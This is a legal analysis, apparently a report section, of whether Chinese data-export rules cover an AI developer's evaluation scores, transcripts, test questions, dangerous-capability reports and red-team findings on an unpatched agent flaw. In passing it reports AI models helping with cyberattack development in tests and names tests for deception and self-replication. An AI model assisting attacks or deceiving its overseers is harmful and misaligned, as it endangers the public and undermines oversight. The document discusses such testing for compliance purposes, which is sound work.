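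The stricter reading is also hard to apply in a sector without rules, because the company may not know where to send its report. Other provisions deal with this problem. For example, Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) explains that a company without a sector regulator files its annual risk assessment with the provincial or national cyberspace authority. Article 29 has no such fallback for reports of important data, which suggests that its drafters expected sector or regional rules to name the recipient.

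Even where the duty to report applies, the text sets no waiting period. Under the literal wording of Article 37, the developer could report its red-team findings on Monday and email them to the university on Tuesday, provided that no authority had designated them as important data before then. Regulators must notify companies promptly once they confirm that data is important, but the regulations set no deadline for deciding. A developer that sent the findings at once would comply with the wording, but it would be in a weak position if the flaw then caused serious damage, because its own report would show that it had foreseen the danger.

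Companies have some reason not to report early, because confirmation brings the yearly risk assessments and other domestic duties. Fangda Partners' *China's New Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) recommends that companies identify and inventory their important data, but adds that they "must carefully consider" whether to report what they find. That advice predates the CAC's May 2025 answers, and a company whose regulator has issued reporting rules now has less room to treat reporting as optional.

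### Is a Beijing developer in a sector without rules?

The CAC's protection is easiest to claim when neither a company's industry nor its region has published anything on important data. It is harder for the hypothetical developer to claim because Beijing has. The Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's explanation of the city's 2024 export rules describes reference rules for grading data, with 13 categories and 41 subcategories, intended to help companies identify important data. These reference rules are part of the management measures for Beijing's free trade zone, which the national coordination mechanism approved.

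A developer registered in the zone would therefore find it hard to argue that it had no rules for identifying important data. The argument is stronger outside the zone, because the measures were written for the zone and the explanation presents the categories as a reference. The CAC's May answer concerned sectors that lack standards, but Article 2 refers to "departments or regions", so a regional authority could end the exemption for companies in its area even if the industry ministry had published nothing.

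The developer's customers may also bring it under another industry's rules. If its agent product runs in cars, for instance, some incident records might contain data covered by the 2026 car guidelines. If the developer decides why and how to process that data, calling itself an AI company would not exempt it from the guidelines.

### The two months after notice

A company that wants to keep exporting important data must apply for a security assessment within two months after an authority notifies it that the data is important or announces this publicly. The CAC confirmed in October 2025 that it would not extend this period. According to Zhou, the CAC advised companies with complicated exports to prepare their applications while identification is still under way.

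Lawyers differ over when the two months begin. According to Ding, the period starts when an authority publishes classification standards for the industry or tells companies to begin identifying their data. According to summaries by China Briefing and Arnold & Porter, it starts when the authority notifies a company that specific data is important or publicly announces that it is. The second reading fits Article 2 better, because a general instruction to start identifying data does not designate any of it as important. The two dates can coincide if an authority publishes a list specific enough for a company to recognise its own data.

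It is also unclear whether exports may continue during the two months. Ding describes the period as a reprieve, and the CAC's wording refers to companies that continue to export, which could suggest that they need not stop. Arnold & Porter advises that transfers should stop until the assessment is complete. Article 37 supports the stricter advice, because it requires important data to pass the assessment before going abroad and makes no exception for pending applications. The two months are a deadline for applying, and no provision in the regulations permits exports in the meantime.

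This would matter more for a shared folder than for an email. Suppose the developer emails its test transcripts to the university in March and an authority designates them as important data in June. The March export was lawful, and Ding concludes from the CAC's answers that companies need not fear retrospective punishment. If the university instead logs in to a shared folder on a server in Beijing to read the transcripts, its access is a continuing export. In June the developer would have to close the folder, or at least remove the transcripts, until it had passed an assessment.

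### Limits of the protection

The protection has two legal sources of different strength. The exemption from assessment is in a State Council regulation, which binds every agency that enforces it. The promise not to punish a company for failing to identify or report important data comes only from the CAC's answers, which the CAC could revise. The police and the state security authorities, which also enforce data security law within their own remits, did not issue those answers.

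Yin and colleagues expect regulators to treat data on high technology with national security relevance as important data or even state secrets, even if no authority has designated it. They think exporting such data without approval is likely to bring enforcement by the CAC, the police or the state security authorities. Their main examples are critical minerals, supply chain bottlenecks and key components, which have little in common with a chatbot's test scores. They cite no case in which an authority punished a company for exporting data the authority had not designated. Their warning is still relevant to a developer whose test records describe, say, how a model performs on a new Chinese chip, because a regulator could designate such records individually.

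Several other rules apply whether or not an authority has designated the data:

- Personal information and state secrets have their own export rules, which the exemption does not affect.
- Data handling that affects or may affect national security must go through a national security review under Article 13 of the 2025 regulations. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases.
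- The Data Security Law provides for export controls on data that belongs to controlled categories.
- A company that provides services to state agencies or operators of critical information infrastructure may not give others the data from that work without the client's consent. If the developer found its agent's flaw while working for a power company, it might need that client's permission to share the report, even with another company in China.

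Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can also intervene in an export that needed no assessment. Under Article 12 of the CAC's 2024 Provisions, they may order a company to correct the problem if they find relatively high risks in its exports or if a data security incident occurs. The company becomes liable if it refuses, or if the incident has serious consequences. Article 11 requires every exporter to protect the data it sends and to report actual or likely security incidents. The developer might therefore need no assessment to send its red-team report but still be at fault for sending it as an unencrypted attachment.

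Once a company has received notice, it cannot use the exemption for the data the notice covers, even if that data is on no public list. The scope of a notice may be debatable. If a regulator designated one red-team report in January, a March report on a different flaw would not automatically be important data, but the developer could no longer plausibly claim that it had never been told to check its reports for important data.

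## What official lists say about AI data

The Beijing developer cannot use the exemption for undesignated data if an official list already covers its test records. Beijing's "negative list" names data that still needs an export procedure, and the edition posted in May 2026 has a section on AI. That section gives "test data" as an example of important data, but two notes beneath it may exclude evaluation results.

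### How a negative list works

Article 6 of the 2024 Provisions lets free trade zones write their own lists of data that needs a security assessment, a standard contract with the recipient, or a certification. The last two are lighter procedures for personal information. According to the law firm Guantao, the provincial cybersecurity commission must approve a zone's list, and the zone then files it with the national internet and data regulators. Tianjin published a list in May 2024 and Beijing in August.

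Data left off the list can go abroad without any of these procedures, but only if the list covers the company's industry. Shanghai's 2026 measures leave companies in all other industries under the national rules. A reinsurer in Shanghai is therefore exempt from these procedures when it exports data that the reinsurance part of the city's list omits, but an AI developer there cannot claim the exemption for its test scores because no part of the list deals with AI.

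Under Beijing's current measures, officials compile the city's list by surveying companies about their data exports, identifying important data, choosing business activities in which exports are frequent and the risk is manageable, and setting volume limits. They identify important data using the industry regulator's rules, or Beijing's own reference rules if the regulator has set no clear criteria. The system does not cover core data.

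### Who may use Beijing's list, and how a company files

The 2024 version of the measures applied only to organisations registered in Beijing's free trade zone. The current version adds the city's demonstration zone for opening up the service sector. The Beijing Municipal Government's filing guide for the list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）*, gives a contact office for each of the city's 16 districts and for its economic development area. The scheme therefore appears to cover all of Beijing, and a developer outside the free trade zone can no longer easily argue that the rules don't apply to it.

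A company files online with copies of its registration and identity documents, an application form and a signed undertaking. The district office has 10 working days to review the file and form a preliminary opinion. City departments then review it together, and the measures give them 10 working days to respond. The company receives one of three results, valid for three years:

- The data is off the list, and the company may export it.
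- The data is on the list, and the company must apply for a security assessment or complete the contract or certification. It has three months to report to the district on those steps.
- The list does not apply to the data, and the company must follow the ordinary national rules.

On the form, the company describes each business use, the data involved, why the data has to go abroad and who will receive it. For important data, it also enters the volume and the name of the authority that designated it. The Beijing developer would have no name to enter for its red-team report. The form was apparently designed for data that had been designated before filing, although a reviewer could still decide that a file falls within the published list.

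The developer could get a written official view of its package about a month after filing, if nobody asks for corrections. The city's data service centres also advise companies on whether the list applies. If a company's exports change after filing, it has 15 working days to update the record. District offices compare actual exports with the filing and can suspend exports that do not match it.

### The AI part of Beijing's list

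Beijing's 2025 list covers nine industries, up from five in 2024. The AI part has the heading "AI training data" and contains two items of important data:

- Item 1 covers high-value sensitive data that relates to the industry's competitiveness and that a company collects or produces during research and design. Its examples are algorithm source code, data on key components, control programs, base model data, data-mining analysis and test data.
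- Item 2 covers audio, images and text whose content may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaks, alters, destroys or misuses it.

Both items apply to model training, algorithm development, product testing and any other activity involving such data. Read alone, they could cover much of the developer's package. For example, a transcript of a model explaining how to make a toxic gas is text with dangerous content that comes from product testing.

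The notes underneath are much narrower. Note 1 applies the part to AI companies that export training data in the form of text, speech or images, and excludes video. Note 2 defines training data as the personal information and important data in the sets of input samples used to train machine-learning models. (Note 3 leaves export-controlled technology to other laws.)

The AI part also loosens the rules on personal information, so a company may want that part to cover its data. For sensitive information used in model training, algorithm development or product testing, Beijing raises the assessment threshold from 10,000 people to 100,000 for text and 50,000 for audio and images. Between 10,000 people and the new thresholds, a contract or certification is enough.

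The developer's incident log contains health details about 12,000 users, so the developer would not need an assessment of that personal information if the higher threshold applied. But the log records a failure, and it does not meet the definition in note 2 unless the developer has used it to train a model. The list's part on retail and modern services also covers software and internet companies, but a note limits it to managing customer memberships, so it does not apply to the log either.

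### Does "test data" include evaluation results?

The argument for including them starts with the ordinary meaning of item 1, which covers product testing among other activities. "Test data" is a natural name for what product testing generates. The drafters also listed a company's source code and control programs as examples, though these are rarely samples for training a model. If the notes limit the item to training samples, these examples have almost no purpose, and lawyers usually try to avoid a reading with that result.

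The argument against is that the notes set the scope of the whole part, and its heading is consistent with them. A score table measures an already trained model and is not an input for training one. "Test data" can also have a narrower technical meaning, the portion of a dataset that developers hold back from training to check the model on unfamiliar examples. In this sense, it includes the test questions but not the model's answers or scores. This would explain why the phrase appears in a part about datasets, though even held-back questions do not strictly fit note 2, because the developer does not train on them.

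The narrower reading is more convincing because the odd examples in item 1 were probably adapted from Beijing's 2024 measures. Those measures included a general rule, for companies in any industry, on high-value sensitive data related to competitiveness, and an entry on AI services that listed source code, key component data and control programs. Item 1 combines nearly the same phrases, and the drafters probably relied on the notes to confine them to training data. Similarly, one item in the retail part covers all other activities, but a note restricts the part to memberships. Still, a district reviewer could take the broader view, and no published ruling appears to settle the point.

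Even on the broader view, test data must be of high value, sensitive and related to the industry's competitiveness to count as important data. Scores the developer has already posted on a public leaderboard would hardly qualify, but unpublished scores that reveal which training methods work best would be more likely to.

Test records can also become training data. If the developer trains its next model on transcripts of the current model's failures, those transcripts become input samples under note 2, and item 2 could then apply to any that contain dangerous content. The wording of item 2, "may endanger", is looser than "directly endanger" in the 2025 regulations. The regulations rank above a city's list, so the developer could argue for the stricter test, but the officials reviewing its filing would be working from the list.

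The 2024 edition, which the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau posted, has the same reference to test data and the same first two notes. It describes the covered activities as "including but not limited to" those listed, while the new edition adds "other" activities involving such data, so the scope is about equally open. Officials' main change to this part of the list was to remove an item that treated data on certain export-restricted technologies as important data, but they did not resolve the ambiguity.

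Officials named other kinds of safety records when they wanted to cover them. The list includes, for example, cockpit recordings from aircraft accidents and undisclosed vulnerabilities in cars, but its AI part mentions neither incidents nor vulnerabilities.

### Beijing's reference rules

The notes on training data do not apply to Beijing's reference rules, which are annexed to its measures. In the current version, the entry on AI services lists training data, algorithm source code, key component data, control programs and similar data that "may affect" national security and the public interest. It does not mention test data, although the word for "and similar" means the entry can cover data it does not name.

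Several general rules in the annex could matter more to the developer:

- High-value sensitive data related to an industry's competitiveness or production safety is important data if a company collects or produces it in research, manufacturing or management.
- The parameters of automatic control systems in fields vital to the economy and people's livelihoods are important data, and so are the control, maintenance and test data of those systems. A test of an AI agent that runs part of a power grid could fall under this rule.
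- Personal information becomes important data once a company holds it on more than 10 million people. For sensitive information the figure is 1 million, or 100,000 if it includes data such as bank accounts or medical treatment.

The developer's log of 12,000 users is far below these volumes, but the full user database of a popular chatbot might exceed them. The annex also gives the example of data that records and tracks military-industry or government customers, so a log with no dangerous content could still need attention because of who the customers are.

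The annex ends with a catch-all entry for data affecting security in other fields, much like factor (q) in Annex G of the 2024 standard. Beijing's entry lists science and technology, networks, the deep sea and low-altitude airspace, but unlike factor (q), it does not name AI. The list is open-ended, so the omission does not exclude AI records, but it weakens any claim that Beijing regards AI security as a sufficient reason to treat them as important data.

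The 2024 version of the annex also had an electronics entry that covered "product test data" for key chips, operating systems and large software. A lawyer could have argued that a large AI model counted as large software. The current version replaces that description with a reference to an industry standard.

These rules explain how to identify data and do not designate particular files. The developer might have to report its most competitively valuable test records under them, but the rules alone would not require the developer to apply for an assessment.

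### The industry ministry's rules

No national or sector catalogue appears to have been published specifically for AI developers. The nearest equivalents are two standards from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises data in industry, telecommunications and software. One is for identifying important data in industry (YD/T 4981-2024, which Beijing's annex now cites for electronics), and the other is for telecommunications (YD/T 3867-2024).

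A 2024 draft compliance guide by 17 industry bodies explains how companies should use these lists. It covers software and information technology service companies, which describes most AI developers. A developer with a telecommunications licence could also have to apply the telecoms standard to data from its telecoms business.

According to the guide, companies judge industrial data from six angles: the generation of state secrets, national security, the secure development of the industry, export-controlled items, the characteristics of particular sectors, and other considerations. Software and information technology services are among the sectors with their own criteria. The guide's outline of the criteria has no heading for AI. The guide mentions "development and test data" as a type of research data, but only to help companies sort their files. Like the 2024 standard, it generally excludes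 data that affects only the company holding it.

Under the guide, companies review their data every year and report a catalogue of important data to the local regulator, for example by 30 September. If the regulator does not approve the catalogue, the company must revise it or identify its data again. It must also update the catalogue within three months if the types or volume of its important data change by 30% or more.

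If the developer counts as a software company, it cannot easily claim the protection that the CAC offers companies in sectors without identification rules. It should check its test records against the ministry's standard and report any that meet the criteria. Beijing's annex gives some reason to doubt that the standard covers AI services, because it cites the ministry's standards for electronics, industrial equipment and telecoms but lists AI under internet services, with its own description. The doubt makes little practical difference to a developer in Beijing, where the city's reference rules cover whatever the ministry's leave out, but it matters more in places with no local rules.

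### The 2026 draft on classifying AI applications

The title of a newer document could easily be mistaken for that of a catalogue of AI data. Mok (2026) reports in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the secretariat of TC260, the committee behind the 2024 standard, issued the document as a draft on 15 July 2026. It is still open for comment, with a closing date of 13 September 2027 according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

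The draft grades AI applications rather than the data they produce. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), a company would classify an application by where it is used, what task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. It would then combine each risk's likelihood and severity to choose one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the most serious risk would determine the overall level. An appendix groups the risks into cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

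China Briefing's account of the draft standard includes no category of important data and no rule on exports. A hospital chatbot could receive a high level because bad advice might injure patients, while its test scores remained general data. Test results for a low-risk coding assistant might be important data if they revealed a serious flaw in software that power stations use. The draft might still affect exports indirectly if it becomes a standard, because a developer that had graded its agent "extraordinarily major" would find it harder to convince a regulator that a report on the agent's weaknesses could do no serious harm.

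### Other zones

Shanghai has extended its negative list from its free trade zone to the whole city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Q&A* (2026). China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that the list covers reinsurance, international shipping, commercial trade and meteorology. It has 109 data items but no section on AI. Under the list's introduction, the national rules apply to industries the list does not cover. China Briefing's suggestion that companies whose data is outside the listed categories may benefit from freer exports is therefore too generous for AI companies. The introduction also bars operators of critical information infrastructure from using the list.

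The Guangdong Provincial Government's measures cover its free trade zone and the Shenzhen side of a technology zone shared with Hong Kong. Companies there decide for themselves whether their data is on the list and report their exports to the zone's managers, without the prior review that Beijing requires. The measures also repeat the national exemption for data that no authority has designated.

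Guangdong's reference rules describe AI services in the same words as Beijing's and Shanghai's, and none of the three includes test data. The annexes are so alike that officials must have worked from a common text, so the shared omission is weaker evidence than three separate decisions to leave test data out would be.

Zhejiang's and Jiangsu's measures use a similar model but apply only inside each province's free trade zone. Zhejiang's zone includes part of Hangzhou, so two AI companies in that city could face different rules depending on their addresses.

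Other places could use the AI section of Beijing's list without writing their own. The measures in Shanghai and Guangdong allow them to follow lists that other zones have formally published. Beijing can also use other zones' lists, but its officials must first study the need and the risks, get approval from the municipal commission and file the result with the national regulators.

### What a local list proves elsewhere

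Beijing's measures apply only to organisations registered in Beijing. If a developer in Chengdu has the same kind of test data as the one in Beijing, Beijing's list does not designate that data as important, even if item 1 covers evaluation results. Only "relevant" departments or regions can end the exemption in Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions, and "relevant" most naturally means having authority over the company or its industry.

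The list is still evidence of how officials think. Regulators elsewhere may consult it when they write their own rules, and a Chengdu developer that had read it could not plausibly claim to be unaware that AI source code might be treated as important data. It is less clear how far the list reflects national policy. Shanghai officials said the national data security coordination mechanism had approved their city's first list, but the current measures in Beijing and Shanghai require only local approval and a filing with national regulators.

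Companies that may not use a local list can rely even less on what it omits. If city officials told a Beijing developer that its score table was not on the city's list, a company in Chengdu could not rely on that answer, because only companies that may use Beijing's list get its exemption. The Chengdu company would have to check the rules for its own industry and region. If those rules had not designated its own score table as important data, it could export the table under the national exemption.

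## Model evaluation results

An ordinary table of benchmark scores is very unlikely to be important data. The transcripts and test questions behind it need more care, because they can contain material that an outsider could misuse. Item A in the Beijing developer's package combines a score table with 2,000 transcripts, so its parts could receive different grades.

An evaluation can include headline scores, full transcripts, the test questions, and a report on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The table shows how Annex G of the 2024 standard and the published lists apply to each of these four parts.

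| Layer | Most relevant factors | Would a leak do direct harm? | Does a list name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | (f) technological strength, (o) trade secrets | Very rarely | Probably not, though Beijing's list mentions "test data" |
| Full transcripts | (h) attack methods, (n) biology, (o) | Only if the model's answers are usable for harm | Beijing's list covers dangerous text used as training data |
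| Test questions | (o), or (h) and (n) if a question contains hazardous detail | Rarely | Possibly, as "test data" in the narrow sense |
| Dangerous-capability report | (f), (h), (n), (q) AI security | Depends on whether it includes a working method | No entry for AI |

### Is a benchmark report a "test report"?

Factor (f) has the most obvious connection to benchmark reports because its examples include "experimental data" and "test reports", but the drafters probably didn't mean AI benchmarks. CISTEC's Japanese translation renders "test reports" with a word for inspection reports, and uses a different word, meaning evaluation, in factor (g) on critical infrastructure. An inspection report listed beside chip layouts and technical plans sounds like a laboratory's findings on a physical product.

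Even if the phrase includes benchmark reports, the reports would still have to fall within the opening words of (f), which concern technological strength, competitiveness or export-controlled items.

Almost any good score is evidence of technological strength, which is why companies publish them. But a score meets the harm test only if leaking it would also do direct damage. A foreign competitor can learn from a score how well a model performs, but not how to build one.

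Some evaluations reveal much more. Suppose the developer trained 40 small models on different mixtures of data and put the results in a table. A competitor could use the table to find the best mixture and save months of experiments. The table would be much closer to the "source code" and "important parameters" in (f), although a leak would still mainly harm the developer.

Beijing's list makes a similar distinction for cars. Its car section covers key technology supported by major national research programmes, including unpublished intellectual property and technical plans, but exempts the model numbers, codes and types of finished designs. A score table also describes a finished product, though in more detail than a model number. The entry doesn't apply to AI companies, but it suggests that a developer whose model came out of a state research programme should be more careful about (f) than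 one that paid for its own research.

### Export-controlled technology

Benchmark reports are only weakly connected to export controls at present. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added several battery technologies. The catalogue in force in June 2026, as translated by CISTEC, has only narrow AI entries, including conversational AI interfaces made specifically for Chinese or minority languages and technology for personalised recommendations. It does not list large language models as such.

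One entry in the catalogue restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5. A developer could therefore learn from an evaluation that its technology is restricted, but reporting a score of 4.6 would not explain how the system works. Another entry covers automated marking technology made specifically for Chinese or minority languages. If the developer used such a tool to mark its transcripts, it should check the catalogue before sending the university the tool along with the marks.

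This connection could soon become stronger, because in October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the main targets are advanced agents and top-ranked foundation models (general-purpose models that companies build products on). If the government adopts the proposal, a benchmark report on a leading model would relate to an export-controlled item and so meet the opening words of (f). The developer would then have to rely on the absence of direct harm to keep the report outside (f).

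The university would have a good argument that, if it may lawfully question a controlled model, a record of the answers should not count as the technology itself. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, but would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad.

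*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials have also cleared models from two leading Chinese developers for use abroad. It would be odd to allow a model abroad but hold back its ordinary benchmark scores. However, technology controls and the rules on important data are separate, and clearance under one does not replace approval under the other.

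Industry guidelines summarised by MLex also focus on the technology. They cover electronics, software and other sectors, and their examples of important data include core designs and source code for export-controlled technologies. MLex's summary does not mention test reports.

### Trade secrets of key enterprises

Unpublished evaluation results can easily be trade secrets. Chinese law generally protects business information as a trade secret if it is not publicly known, has commercial value and is kept confidential. Scores for an unreleased model or a list of the tasks a product fails could meet all three conditions. Factor (o) gives the trade secrets of "key enterprises" as an example of possible important data, so it matters which companies count as key.

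The 2024 standard does not define "key enterprise." However, the trade and logistics section of Beijing's list treats certain customs data about leading companies as important, and the industries it names include AI, chipmaking and biotechnology. This suggests that a major AI developer could plausibly be a key enterprise, though a start-up with 30 employees probably could not.

The same section uses the wording of (o) on unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key enterprises. Its examples are unpublished cargo volumes at major transport hubs, the trade volumes of whole industries and plans for emergency logistics reserves. All of these reveal something about the economy or an industry, rather than just a valuable fact about one company's product.

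If (o) has the same meaning for AI, one developer's scores would hardly ever qualify. A testing institute's database of unpublished results from 30 Chinese developers would be more likely to qualify, because it could show the condition of the whole industry. The harm threshold supports this distinction, since economic harm must be serious for data to count as important, and a leak that helps a rival win some of one developer's customers is mainly a private loss.

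### Transcripts

Most transcripts from a publicly available model reveal little that an outsider could not get by asking it the same questions, so the harm test depends mainly on the few transcripts with unusual content. A transcript that contains a working cyberattack or usable instructions for making a pathogen should be graded like a red-team finding, even if the question came from a routine benchmark.

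Transcripts from tests of AI agents record the tools an agent used, and may accidentally include passwords, server addresses or a customer's files. If the developer tested its agent inside a power company's network, the transcripts could describe critical infrastructure and fall under factor (g). The developer could avoid this by running the tests in a simulated office with invented files.

Quantity could matter too. Developers can use one model's answers as examples to train another to imitate it, which is called distillation. Two thousand transcripts would add very little to a competitor's general-purpose model, but several million with detailed reasoning might transfer valuable abilities. Such a collection would be more closely connected to competitiveness under (f) and (o), whatever the developer called it.

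Political content is a harder case. Chinese safety tests often check whether a model will produce text that the authorities prohibit. Annex E of the 2024 standard lists political and ideological security among its national security considerations, and item (o) includes data that could affect a group's emotions or perceptions. A regulator might cite these provisions to classify a collection of politically sensitive answers as important data. The developer could reply that the answers would mostly embarrass the developer itself, and that a researcher reading them abroad would not directly endanger China. That reply is reasonable, but the developer would be wise to ask its regulator before sending such a collection.

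### Test questions

When test questions leak, developers can train their models on them, which makes later scores less reliable. Evaluators therefore keep some questions private. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used private question sets on cyberattacks and biology alongside public benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Leaked test questions mainly harm the test's owner, who can write new ones. The harm would be greater if a question contained a partly completed attack or a hazardous laboratory procedure.

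Beijing's list supports the view that "test data" can mean material used to run a test. In its section on self-driving cars, the term refers to accident scenes, dangerous situations and unusual cases in a library of driving scenarios. That entry applies only to large collections linked to location data, such as those from more than 100,000 vehicles. It makes test questions a slightly more natural match for "test data" than scores are, but it does not show that every set of test questions is important data.

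### Reports on dangerous capabilities

A report that gives only a percentage, such as a model solving 21% of a set of hacking tasks, is usually closer to a headline score. The percentage might help an attacker choose a model, but the attacker would still have to find a target and carry out the attack. A report that includes the model's solutions belongs with red-team findings if an attacker could use them immediately.

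An unreleased model could be an exception. Suppose the developer found that its newest model could break into well-protected networks without human help. Even a short summary would reveal something about China's cyber capabilities that foreign governments could not measure themselves. Officials might see this as a matter of national security, for which general harm is enough. Factor (f) could also apply because the result concerns technological strength. The developer could still argue that the harm was indirect, but an authority would have a stronger reason to designate this kind of score table as important data than any other kind.

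The argument from AI security adds little here, because leaking a routine capability report would not normally damage the country's security.

### Publication

Publication removes most of the harm that could make evaluation results important data, because results that are already public cannot be leaked. Some factors also depend on secrecy, such as factor (h), which covers undisclosed attack methods, and factor (o), which covers trade secrets. Beijing's list similarly exempts business data of major ports and other transport hubs if listed companies have disclosed it in their annual reports.

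Factor (f) is not limited to undisclosed data, so a published report could still match it. The match would rarely matter, because sending a foreign university a report it could already download would cause almost no additional harm. Someone could still alter or destroy a public record, but a forged leaderboard would pose little danger to the country.

The first posting, however, may itself be an export. A developer that uploads its scores to an American website sends them abroad. If it posts them on its own website in Beijing, foreign readers can download them. Both appear to be exports under the CAC's definition, which includes remote access.

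Posting data on a public web page should arguably count as an export, even though the export procedures seem to assume a known recipient. Beijing's filing form, for example, includes a question about who will receive the data, which a company posting publicly cannot answer definitely. But if posting were not an export, a company could publish to the whole world a file that it could not lawfully email to one professor abroad. Treating posting as an export also causes little trouble for ordinary websites, because general data without personal information can leave China freely.

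The developer should therefore grade its results before posting them. If an authority has designated a file as important data, publishing it without an assessment would probably break the rule, and the developer could not excuse this afterwards by saying the file was public. If the file is general data without personal information, the developer may post it, and the university can then download it without further arrangement.

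### The exemption for academic cooperation

Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2024 Provisions lets data be exported for academic cooperation without a security assessment, a standard contract or certification. The exemption does not cover important data, so test results that count as important data cannot be exported freely, even as part of a joint research project.

The exemption also makes little difference to general data without personal information, which could leave China freely anyway. Its main use may be to reassure cautious lawyers or officials, because the developer can show them a rule that names academic cooperation instead of relying only on the general principle that most data may leave.

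In English translation, the wording covers data generated "during" such cooperation. Scores that the developer produced for a product launch a year before the project started might not qualify, but the developer could still export them as general data.

Personal information is a more likely problem. If the transcripts name the people who marked them, the Article 3 exemption does not apply. A few names would be far below the volumes that require an assessment, but the developer can avoid some legal work by replacing the names with codes that cannot be traced to the markers.

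### The 2025 standard for scientific data

China issued a separate recommended standard on grading scientific data, GB/T 43705-2025, on 24 January 2025. SAMR's *Guidelines for security classification and grading of scientific data* (2025) defines scientific data broadly enough to include AI evaluations, since the definition covers original and derived records from science and engineering and other data that researchers can use. The Ministry of Science and Technology proposed the standard, which is meant mainly for institutions that manage scientific data.

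It relies on the 2024 standard and considers harm to the same interests, from national security to the rights of individuals, so it does not offer a way around the rules on important data. Its sample classifications cover agricultural science, high-energy physics and geomagnetic data, so they give an AI developer little direct guidance.

The introduction warns that data in the same scientific category can need different levels of protection, and that applying the strictest level to the whole category leads to too little sharing. This supports grading the scores, the questions and any dangerous transcripts separately.

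### What Chinese institutions publish

Chinese institutions already publish some results of AI safety tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, released risk ratings in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

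CAICT has also published more specific findings. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories. It also reported that harmful outputs from another, unnamed Chinese model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them. For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited companies to register and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

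In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published an English-language report called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. These risks bear directly on AI security, yet the laboratory made its results available to readers worldwide.

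These publications are good evidence that Chinese authorities do not regard all safety results as important data. CAICT works under the ministry that supervises data in the software industry, so it is unlikely to regularly publish material that the ministry wants to keep in China. But most of the results CAICT reported were anonymised, according to ChinAI, and ratings and percentages reveal much less than full transcripts. A state institute can also consult officials more easily than a private company. CAICT's example therefore helps the developer defend sending a table of scores abroad, but is weaker support for sending all the material behind it.

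### The American test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 shows how foreigners can get detailed safety results without a Chinese company exporting any test records. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the model's weights in June. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's API, and generated the transcripts and scores itself.

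The results covered more than ordinary benchmarks. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests of developing cyberattacks, though it refused most openly malicious requests. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check its own setup, but Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. The only Chinese test results in the report were therefore ones Z.ai had already published.

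CAISI's tests make it harder to argue that leaking similar scores would be dangerous, since any capable laboratory can measure an open model for itself. This reasoning is weaker for a closed model, and weakest for one that nobody outside the company can use. Because the Chinese rule never applied to CAISI's tests, they do not establish that Z.ai could freely export its own unpublished records.

### Can the developer send item A?

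The developer can send the score table and most of the transcripts without a security assessment if they contain ordinary results for a released model. It should first remove personal information, passwords and details of customers' systems. If its staff find 15 transcripts with working attacks or usable instructions for making a toxic substance, they should take those out and grade them separately.

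Whether item A counts as important data under Beijing's list depends partly on the "test data" entry, which probably covers only data for training models. If so, the list does not apply to item A, and the developer can use the national exemption for undesignated data. If a district reviewer reads the entry more broadly, the developer can argue that ordinary scores are not high-value sensitive data. That argument would be harder to make for the table comparing 40 training recipes, so the developer should leave the table out of the export until it receives an official answer.

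The developer should also ask what the university plans to do with the transcripts. If the researchers want to train a model on them, the developer would arguably be exporting training data, and the list's entry on dangerous text could apply. A written agreement to use the transcripts only for analysis would make the purpose clear, but dangerous transcripts would still be unsafe to send.

A developer in Chengdu could send the same cleaned version of item A under the national exemption, as long as no relevant authority had designated any of it as important data. But DLA Piper thinks local lists such as Beijing's may influence regulators across China, so the developer would have reason to ask its regulator before exporting a table of training recipes.

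## Red-team findings and security vulnerabilities

Red-team reports match Annex G more closely than any other kind of AI record, because a good one explains how to attack something, and factor (h) covers undisclosed attack methods and undisclosed major vulnerabilities. Item B in the Beijing developer's package is a red-team report on an unpatched flaw in an agent product that customers are using. Even if the report is not important data, separate 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities probably stop the developer from sending it.

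### What factor (h) requires

On the narrower reading of (h), a finding must meet three conditions, two from the factor itself and one from the harm test in clause 6.5(b):

1. It contains an undisclosed attack method, a way of making attack tools, or information that assists attacks.
2. Someone could use it for a cyberattack on a key target.
3. A leak would directly harm national security, or do serious direct harm to the economy, social order or the public interest.

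Most red-team findings meet the first condition, but the other two exclude many of them.

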